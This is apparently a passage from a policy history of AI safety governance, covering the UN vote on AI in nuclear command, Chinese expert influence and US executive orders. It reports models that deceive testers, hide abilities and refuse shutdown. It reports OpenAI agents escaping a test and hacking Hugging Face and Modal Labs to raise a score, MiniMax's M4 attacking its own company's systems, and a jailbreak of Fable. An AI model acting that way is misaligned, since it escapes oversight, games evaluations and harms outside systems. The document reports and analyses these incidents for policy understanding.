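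The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it.

| Country | Vote | Its objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, Britain and France | Against | The text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the objections of the other nuclear-armed states |
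| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out other nuclear risks from AI and ignored differences in how states run their systems |

India abstained too, and the United Nations also recorded North Korea, Israel, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic as voting against. Britain and France opposed the text even though it approvingly quoted their own promise of human control. The United States and China, whose statement in Lima had served as a model, didn't support it either.

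These votes show that the nuclear powers are willing to say that a human will decide, but not to let other countries set rules for the systems that advise that human. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear powers opposed even a non-binding text because it could create expectations about how they ought to behave. The votes do not show that any of the governments had abandoned human control. The United States, Britain and France objected to what the text left out, which is reasonable if AI can make early warning more reliable.

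American policy towards international rules had also hardened. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes a companion resolution on military AI in general. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024, under Biden. In 2025 it voted against, joined only by Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi, and warned of a global regime "designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". A delegation with that view would probably have rejected the nuclear resolution whatever it thought about human control.

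The summits on military AI that began in The Hague in 2023 have followed a similar course. The United States and China both supported the call to action from the first. The United States endorsed the text from the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither country was among the 35 that endorsed a declaration at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* calls the UN resolution a cautious move towards reducing risk, but one still limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The resolution did at least put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda for the session that began in autumn 2026, so the nuclear powers would have to explain their positions again.

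### A promise that nobody can check

Inspectors could not easily confirm that either country is keeping its word. A Chinese officer visiting an American command post would see people at screens but could not tell how much of their judgement came from software. The officer would need to examine the code and the data behind it. The United States could hardly allow this, because learning how a system recognises missiles would also show China how to fool it. Even a complete inspection would be out of date after the next software update.

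Sceptics can argue that the Lima statement changed nothing. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Even MacCarthy and Schonander, who favour talks with China, think that each country had already decided for its own reasons to keep humans in control, and that the only thing to negotiate was when and where to announce it.

If they are right, verification matters less than it would for most arms agreements. A country might cheat on a warhead limit because extra warheads are useful, but no president has an obvious reason to want a machine that could start a nuclear war without permission. Xi perhaps has less reason than most, because the Communist Party works so hard to keep the armed forces under its command. The temptation to automate would come from fear of a surprise attack that killed the leadership, which neither country can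 remove with a statement about AI.

The case for the statement is that it was a start. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called it a big victory for Biden, after China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months. Sullivan thought it showed that the two governments could cooperate on nuclear risks and AI safety while competing in almost everything else. Officials in both countries can also cite it. For example, a Chinese general who proposed an automatic launch system would now have to explain why Xi's public position should change.

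The sceptics have the stronger case on nuclear practice, since there is no sign that either military changed what it did because of the Lima statement. The statement achieved more in diplomacy, though less than Sullivan claims. It showed that Beijing would accept an American proposal on AI and nuclear weapons if the proposal was narrow enough and required no concessions. The two governments then built very little on it for the next eighteen months, and when official talks on AI resumed in 2026, they focused more on hacking and misuse than on nuclear weapons.

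A more demanding agreement would cover the earlier steps. For example, each government could promise that a person will confirm any warning of attack, using at least two independent kinds of sensor, before it reaches the president. The other side couldn't verify that promise either, but it would require both militaries to examine their warning systems and perhaps change them, which the Lima sentence did not require.

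## How Chinese scientists' warnings entered Chinese policy

By the time Xi accepted the Lima sentence in November 2024, a small group of Chinese experts had been warning for several years that advanced AI could escape human control. The fullest account is by Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, who drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Communist Party documents. Their study focuses on the experts, so it may give them more credit than a history of the regulators would. But it includes enough names and dates for readers to distinguish documented links between the experts and Chinese policy from guesses based on timing.

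### Four advisers and their access

Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner who helped found IDAIS, has the most scientific prestige of the group. He leads Tsinghua University's College of AI and an institute whose undergraduate programme supplies many of China's leading AI start-ups with talent, and Xi has praised his work in a public letter. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao compared AI to a new species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xi's letter probably makes it safer for Yao to say such things in public, but it doesn't show that Xi asks him for advice about AI.

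Xue Lan has the most direct access. He has advised the State Council and chaired an expert committee for the Ministry of Science and Technology, and he heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which makes recommendations on China's AI rules. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who leads Tsinghua's side of the dialogue with Brookings, has diplomatic connections. In 2019 she led work on a set of AI principles, one of which was that AI should be safe and controllable.

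Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, directs a safety institute for the city of Beijing and sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. He also signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American non-profit that wants governments to restrain AI development.

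None of the four writes regulations. Their posts are public, but what they tell officials in private usually isn't. They also have to stay within limits. Singer and colleagues note that Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials, so three of the four work for an institution unlikely to promote a cause the leadership opposes.

### From an ethics code to the Politburo

The earliest link is also one of the best documented. In 2021 the committee that Xue chaired published ethical norms for AI that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The IDAIS dialogues with foreign scientists can't have been responsible, because they began two years later. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The phrase is ordinary enough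 that Xi's speechwriters could have found it in many places, but Xue, a Chinese adviser, had helped put it into an official text five years earlier.

The norms had little visible effect on the binding rules that followed. Between 2021 and 2023, China regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and then chatbots. Singer and colleagues think it did so mainly to protect the Party's control of information.

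But Chinese diplomats were already using stronger language. In July 2023 Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. At the same briefing, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The IDAIS scientists first asked for shutdown powers that October, so Zhang can't have got the idea from their statement. He might have got it from Zeng, but nobody has documented that.

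Britain invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 despite considerable controversy, and China signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. At the summit, Britain and the United States also announced the first government AI safety institutes. According to Singer and colleagues, this made some of China's leading AI experts want a counterpart. It also gave them an argument that didn't depend on fear of AI, since a country without an institute would have nobody to send when the institutes met. China's attendance and signature are on record, but the summit's effect on China's leaders is an inference. They had launched their own Global AI Governance Initiative a few weeks earlier, so they already wanted a part in such discussions.

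At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Brian Tse of Concordia AI told ministers about the Beijing red lines and urged governments to agree on their own. *Concordia AI at the AI Seoul Summit*, in Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China, reproduces the speech. Tse, like Bengio, could therefore have brought the scientists' phrase "explicit human approval" to Seoul. However, officials had probably settled the ministers' text before he spoke, and China didn't sign it.

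In June 2024, the American-based physicist Max Tegmark publicly raised the idea of a Chinese institute at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. In July the Party's leaders held the Third Plenum, which sets economic and social policy for the next five years. Its decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system".

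There is only weak evidence that the panel discussion in June influenced the Party's decision. The Party spends months drafting such decisions, so the discussion probably came too late to matter. The decision did not specify which dangers the goal was meant to address. It listed the goal alongside public safety problems such as pandemics, but the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations", not loss of control. However, a senior official in Jiangsu Province wrote in the *People's Daily* that meeting the goal would require research on "frontier safety technology", which suggests that at least some officials interpreted the goal as the scientists did.

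The decision set off a competition. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai founded institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's national institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the UN with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". A coalition with almost the same name later won the competition.

In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance, a trade body guided by the industry ministry, published safety commitments from seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The companies promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including with simulated attacks. Singer and colleagues later pointed out in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that these promises closely mirror the ones AI developers had made in Seoul. This similarity strongly links the Chinese commitments to Seoul, but any link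 to the four advisers is inferred.

CnAISDA launched in Paris in February 2025. It is directly connected to the scientists, because Yao, Xue and Zeng are among its leaders and Fu publicly announced it.

Two months later the Politburo held only its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges", and Xi called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think this suggests that the CnAISDA group may be influencing China's leaders. Zhang and colleagues point out that seven months before the session, Yao and Xue had signed the Venice statement, which asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies.

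There is a simpler explanation for the wording, although that sequence is suggestive. Since the early 2000s, China has used a single national system for emergencies, from floods to epidemics, and its law divides the work into stages that include monitoring, early warning and response. An official who had decided that AI was dangerous would naturally use the same terms. The government had already listed AI safety in its national emergency plan in February 2025, next to earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zheng Nanning, the academic known to have lectured at the Politburo session, is not one of the four advisers. His lecture shows that a scientist can speak directly to the leadership, but it is not evidence that the IDAIS scientists' ideas reached it.

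### What CnAISDA does and lacks

CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. The government therefore did not have to choose between the rivals in Beijing and Shanghai. One of the ministry's bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little background in AI safety but coordinates associations in industries such as semiconductors. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to advocate for development.

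At its launch, CnAISDA had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own. Britain's institute had started with about £50 million a year and more than a hundred employees. Britain's and America's institutes test new models, while CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. Its website was only in English. Its name also varied by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

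The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris is the clearest case of the scientists' language reaching a body with official backing. It calls for scientific consensus on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, which is very close to what Yao and Xue signed in Venice. But the Chinese version calls for early warning about such systems without mentioning thresholds, so a Chinese official who read it would find a less specific proposal than a foreign delegate reading the English version.

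It is unclear how official CnAISDA's backing is. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support", and an official from the National Development and Reform Commission has publicly confirmed this. But no agency has published a mandate giving CnAISDA authority over Chinese companies.

In July 2025 CnAISDA held public panels at the World AI Conference on topics such as how countries could verify an AI agreement. It also convened the session where companies updated their safety commitments. The new version calls for signatories to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields". Five companies joined, but DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, did not sign the second. DeepSeek had reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking, though it didn't publish the results.

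A year later, CnAISDA brought more than 70 people together for a closed-door discussion of how to test frontier models and whether countries could recognise each other's standards. They included members of delegations from Britain, the United States and India, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Yao described his Tsinghua team's work on automated testing and named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". The institute's account describes CnAISDA as "Representing China". Chinese experts still meet foreigners through CnAISDA, but their discussions have become more technical.

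Some outsiders think it is a mistake to look for a single Chinese institute. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Triolo describes a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the tools for testing models while groups in Beijing work out which risks to test for. The Shanghai AI Laboratory may be the country's most capable tester, but it also builds its own models, so it would be judging its competitors. Triolo also found little public evidence that it has legal power to demand access to another company's model before release. Britain's institute also depends largely on companies' cooperation, but it doesn't sell a rival product.

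### Three versions of a safety framework

The scientists' concerns are easiest to find in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has published every September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework is advisory and non-binding.

In the first version, the committee wrote that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and end up competing with humans for control. In 2025 it added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. The committee also added a warning that terrorists might learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and suggested keeping such material out of training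 data. Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably involves such dual-use knowledge.

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), goes further. It says that AI has begun to improve itself, with each advance helping to produce the next, and that people should watch whether it will exceed their ability to predict and control it. It also describes models that deceive the people testing them, hide what they can do and refuse to shut down. TC260 promises to study common rules for catastrophic risks.

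These passages overlap with the Beijing red lines on self-improvement, power seeking and deception, but the scientists are not the only possible source. The framework attributes its examples of misbehaving models to reports from the AI industry. In one example, a model broke out of its test environment and hacked into a real outside system. This closely resembles what an OpenAI model had done to Hugging Face two months earlier, so the drafters could have taken it from the news.

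Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, names two of the bodies that worked on the framework, both close to the internet regulator, and otherwise mentions only research institutes and companies. A list of who proposed each passage would be much better evidence of influence than the similarity of the ideas.

The framework's drafters also call promoting AI innovation the "first priority", and their list of safety risks includes foreign export controls that cut China off from chips. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version kept the Party's "unwavering focus" on risky content alongside the new dangers.

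### What the binding rules require

Chinese regulators have imposed plenty of obligations on AI companies, though few of them concern the dangers in the scientists' statements.

| Measure | Status | Main subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding | Security assessment before launch, covering "core socialist values", discrimination and individual rights |
| Basic security requirements for generative AI (April 2025) | Recommended standard | 31 risks, such as forbidden content, bias and unreliable service |
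| Amended Cybersecurity Law (October 2025) | Binding, but without detailed duties for developers | State support for AI, ethics, and monitoring of risks |
| Ethics review measures (final trial version, April 2026) | Binding | Committees that check for danger to human life and to the social order |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Guidelines | Detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour |
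| Rules on AI companions (July 2026) | Binding | Services that offer continuous emotional interaction |

The amended Cybersecurity Law matters mostly for the later rules it makes possible. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that the law's new article on AI gives regulators a statutory basis for such rules. Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, treats the article as a signal of policy.

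The ethics measures could in principle block a dangerous model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The draft requires companies and universities to set up or hire review committees to confirm that their AI neither endangers lives nor undermines the Party-led social order. A committee could, for example, refuse to approve a model that helps people make pathogens. But the developer appoints the committee, and the draft sets a broad duty to protect lives without requiring a specific test that models must pass.

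The rule on companions shows that the government will place some burdens on industry, but only limited ones. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the draft required a human to take over when a user talked about suicide. The final rule requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contacting a guardian or emergency contact.

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "a widely recognized safety governance framework", but it is a diplomatic proposal to other countries and requires nothing of Chinese developers. The Party's recommendations for the current five-year plan, which runs to 2030, call for better AI laws and ethical standards as part of a much larger drive to spread AI through the economy.

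No Chinese measure published by early December 2026 appears to require developers to test their models for help with weapons or for loss of control, and to hold back those that fail. The closest steps concern hacking. In May 2026 the national computer emergency team announced an initiative to test AI cybersecurity under the guidance of several agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026). A government research institute had already tested fifteen Chinese code-writing models and rated two high-risk. One of its measures was how often an amateur could get complete attack code, which is close to what Western researchers call uplift. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a state-led benchmark begun in July is instead aimed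 at data leaks and false answers.

China may adopt more AI rules. In August, a senior foreign ministry official said the country was speeding up research into a broader AI law. The legislature has had such a law on its work plans since 2025 but has not published an official draft. According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of news reports, officials in November described planned safety standards that would cover AI from development to use, but gave no timetable.

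A lack of capacity does not explain the gap. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* points out that Chinese regulators already make companies filter training data and test models extensively to prevent forbidden output. These rules are much more demanding than anything Europe or America requires for catastrophic risks. The ministry that requires companies to test thousands of answers about politics could add questions about viruses, although it would need biologists to design them.

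### What Chinese companies do

Voluntary commitments have not filled the gap so far. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and only nine of those had results at or before launch (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). The figures probably make the companies look somewhat worse than they are, because many of the models predate the December 2024 commitments and some companies may have run tests without publishing the results. But a promise to test is hard to check if the results stay private, and the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments hadn't fulfilled those by late 2025 either.

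Chinese AI companies have begun to change how they release their most advanced models. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the Party-run *Global Times*, reports that DeepSeek has published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing such models. MiniMax left some abilities out of the public version of its M4 model and will offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions. During tests, M4 had broken out of its isolated environment and attacked the company's own systems, which would worry a company even without scientists' warnings. MiniMax may also have limited these abilities to domestic institutions to prepare for the export controls on advanced AI that China had proposed in October.

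### Persuasion or prestige

One explanation is that the experts persuaded China's leaders that advanced AI is dangerous. The other is that the leaders wanted a place in international talks and found that safety language would get them one.

The case that the government backed CnAISDA for prestige is strong. The safety institutes had formed an international network without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) presented CnAISDA as a way "to take a seat at the table". Singer and colleagues think the experts' fears are sincere but conclude that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. CnAISDA has an English website, no budget and no power over companies, as one would expect of a body created for that purpose. The safety framework may also be partly for foreigners, since the official announcement describes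 it as carrying out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the text comes with a full English translation.

Prestige explains less well what Chinese leaders tell their own officials. An emergency plan for local governments does little to impress foreign diplomats, and neither does a Politburo lecture, although its published summary might. The timing also fits the prestige explanation poorly. Early in 2025 the new American administration was openly impatient with talk of AI safety, so such talk could bring China less prestige in Washington just as the Politburo was taking it up. A supporter of the explanation could answer that American indifference gave China a chance to lead other countries. In July 2026, 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, founded a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

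Graylin and Triolo went to the same conference that month and came back with different impressions. Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" still mostly meant controlling information, and that Chinese laboratories treated it as a compliance issue. Triolo described Xi's remarks on safety as groundbreaking and quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me". Both can be right, since a leader's speech may take years to change what regulators check.

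In May 2026, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had moved up Beijing's agenda largely because the technology had advanced and partly because Chinese groups kept raising it, but that the leaders had not made up their minds. This more modest account of persuasion fits the record better than either simpler explanation.

China's leaders also have self-interested reasons to worry about AI, whatever scientists or diplomats tell them. In September 2026 China's state security minister warned that American models such as Mythos could threaten the country's critical infrastructure. The Communist Party has spent decades making sure nothing in China escapes its control, so it would readily see why an uncontrollable machine is a problem.

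Measures that hold back China's own AI companies would be the best evidence that its leaders are worried and not just seeking prestige. A government can get a seat in international talks with speeches and an English website, so it has no diplomatic need to delay its companies' best models. If Beijing required tests for biological and hacking risks, gave an independent body the power to demand access before release, and then blocked a national champion's model, prestige would be a poor explanation. Money and staff for domestic testing at CnAISDA would be weaker evidence of concern. If official warnings faded once China had secured its place in the talks, that would be evidence for the prestige explanation.

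Even a decision to block a model would not prove that the scientists had persuaded officials, because a serious accident could lead to the same decision. To show the scientists' influence, historians would need an internal memo that cites one of the advisers, or a rule with a distinctive feature of the scientists' proposals. A legal threshold set deliberately short of a red line, as in the Venice statement, could be such a feature. The evidence would be stronger if the threshold appeared in Chinese.

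## How US policy responded to the warnings

The US government adopted a version of one of the scientists' main requests before they made it. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report their largest training runs to the government. The Oxford group published its statement the next day, and the Beijing red lines came five months later. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025, and for more than a year his officials treated AI safety mainly as an obstacle to American companies. In 2026 they partly reversed this position, and in June they made an American company withdraw two models.

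### Reports without limits

Biden's order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report any cluster of computers able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in about twelve days.

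Developers had to explain how they protected their models from theft and hand over the results of certain safety tests. The tests covered help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws, and "self-replication or propagation", so they overlapped with three of the five Beijing red lines. But the reporting rule set no limits, so a company could have reported that its model helped amateurs make a virus and then released it anyway.

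The IDAIS statements can't have influenced the order, although individual members of the group might have. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, alongside Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But a few days before the hearing, seven AI companies had already promised the White House that they would consider self-replication in their tests.

### From safety to opportunity

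Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office. The immediate cause was his election on a Republican platform that had promised the repeal and called the order a hindrance to innovation. Three days later he issued his own order, which effectively ended the safety-testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" and that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead (The Spectator's speech transcript, *Read*). The Associated Press (2025) reported that the United States did not join the more than 60 countries, including China, that signed the summit's statement.

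Vance also cautioned against working with "hostile foreign adversaries" on AI, as Stancy (2025) reported in *'Deregulatory flavor'*. This was a setback for the IDAIS scientists, because the main appeal of their text was that Chinese experts had signed it too.

In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and that the institute's standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had already arranged to see major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and it kept operating under its new name. When the government wanted to test models a year later, it could still send them there.

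The AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for "global dominance" and directed agencies to remove regulations that slowed companies down. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) treats the plan as a hands-off policy, which is mostly right. But the plan also assigned CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, including whether they could help with hacking and weapons. It gave much less attention to loss of control.

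Trump's officials justified these changes by pointing to competition with China and the cost of regulation. They did not claim to have new evidence that the models were safe.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking abilities, though no law required this. The company gave access to only about 50 companies.

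When Anthropic planned to expand Mythos access to about 120 companies, the White House objected on security grounds. It also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government users, but Anthropic denied having a shortage. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was already using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models for CAISI to review.

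Platformer attributes the administration's change of mind to Mythos. Its author discloses that a fiancé works at Anthropic, but Klare also counts Mythos among the main causes. He adds others, including evidence of models getting around their safeguards and a dispute over who decides how the military uses AI. The mood had begun to change before Mythos. In February a campaigner for AI safeguards told The New York Times that the political mood had shifted, "mostly because the capabilities are increasing".

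Officials who had heard about catastrophic AI for years without acting could now watch a model find security flaws in software their own departments used. This was harder to dismiss than a prediction because intelligence agencies could test the capability themselves.

### The order of June 2026

By May, officials had drafted an executive order on early government access to powerful models. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but Binkley and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* that he had changed his mind. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* that he feared it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness.

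Trump had heard this argument from people in the industry. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that David Sacks, who had recently left as White House AI czar, and Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg played key roles in lobbying him.

Trump signed a milder version of the May draft executive order on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the two texts. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and the signed order allows 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. Companies influenced this change, and few changes in US AI policy have such well-documented outside influence.

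Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the NSA's director uses them to decide when a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model, and can help choose those partners. A bank or a power company might then use the model to fix its own systems before attackers get access to it.

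Under the order's wording, the 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, which may come before public release. News reports, including NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), often described them as running up to public release. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this arrangement to create a licensing requirement.

The table compares the scientists' main requests of 2024 with the two presidents' orders.

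| Request in Beijing or Venice | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register models or training runs above a threshold | Mandatory reports above 10²⁶ operations | Developers may ask whether a model is covered |
| Make developers show that a model is safe | Mandatory reports of test results, without a general power to block release | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |
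| Set red lines, including on replication, weapons and hacking | Reports on tests related to all three | A classified threshold for hacking |
| Create an authority to respond to AI accidents | An advisory board on AI security, including incident response | A clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Spend a third, or a significant fraction, of AI research budgets on safety | No requirement | No requirement |

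Trump's order is weaker than Biden's on disclosure and narrower in its concerns, with nothing specific about biological weapons or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, describes a shift from "AI safety", such as making systems follow human values, to "AI security", such as protection from cyberattacks. It also warns that the voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer declined to take part.

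The shift helps explain which of the scientists' concerns gained support in Washington. Security agencies already employ people to stop foreign hackers, so AI that helps hackers falls within their work, but no one has an established responsibility for AI that resists its developers.

On 5 June Trump also signed a memorandum on AI in national security that requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", language the IDAIS group might have used. The memorandum also lets the government drop suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy. Klare connects this provision to a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon therefore had its own reason to care about control, because it did not want a contractor controlling how it used AI.

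### Two models withdrawn

Ten days after Trump signed an order stating that it created no licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable, a version of the same model built for wider sale. According to Fortune's *Anthropic clash with U.S. government* (2026), the department acted after the discovery of a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) that could have given Fable's users the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

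In Beijing, the scientists had asked governments to stop a company from offering a dangerous model unless it could show that its safeguards worked. Commerce's action against one company came closer to this than anything else in Washington. But the Venice group had also wanted independent auditors and thresholds agreed in advance, and Commerce did not publish a test that other companies could apply to their own models.

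The choice of company also makes the motive harder to judge. Trump had called Anthropic's staff "leftwing nut jobs", and the Pentagon had already declared the company a supply-chain risk. The jailbreak was a real security problem, but a company on better terms with the White House might have got more time to fix it. But OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company affected. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats these interventions as licensing in practice.

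### The employees' letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. The agents had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. They did both to get a better score on a hacking test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused training, and Altman said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

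A week later, employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that they might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

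The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the* that the letter's signatories wanted mechanisms that would make a slowdown possible later. The letter did not call for a slowdown itself. A slowdown would require a way to tell whether rivals in California or Beijing were also holding back. In Venice two years earlier, the IDAIS scientists had asked for research into this kind of verification.

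Other scientists had raised the same danger only days before. On 16 July, Nobel laureates and AI experts meeting in Italy issued the Rome Declaration, which called for measures to prevent fully automated self-improvement in AI systems that people could not monitor and halt. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that participants included experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of them may have shared the idea with their colleagues. But people inside these companies could already see AI writing most of their code, and the Hugging Face incident happened between the two statements.

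### What Amodei and Altman proposed

In September Amodei went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they make models more capable so that work on preventing harm could keep up. One reason he gave was the speed of progress since the summer. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call.

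On 30 November both Amodei and OpenAI published more detailed plans. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. It also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed OpenAI's plan. It proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that nobody pass each limit without showing adequate safeguards (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

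OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki had proposed the measure a week earlier.

A limit based on perplexity would be less open to argument than the Beijing red lines, but Pachocki himself considers perplexity hard to compare between companies (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements that come from letting a model reason at length before it answers. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published scores because they come from its own private code. The company didn't name a first limit, a timetable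 or anyone to enforce the plan.

OpenAI's plan resembles the Venice statement, in which the scientists asked for more evidence of safety as models crossed successive thresholds. Pachocki had also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in 2025, so he knew of the scientists' campaign. But Anthropic had published a policy with the same basic structure in September 2023, before IDAIS first met, so Pachocki could have taken the idea from a competitor.

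Some companies have already changed their conduct. According to Faisal, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September for safety reviews, and Amodei said that Anthropic would delay training its next generation by at least six weeks. These delays set the companies back against their competitors, though each company decides when its own pause ends.

### Trump's dismissal and the charge of self-interest

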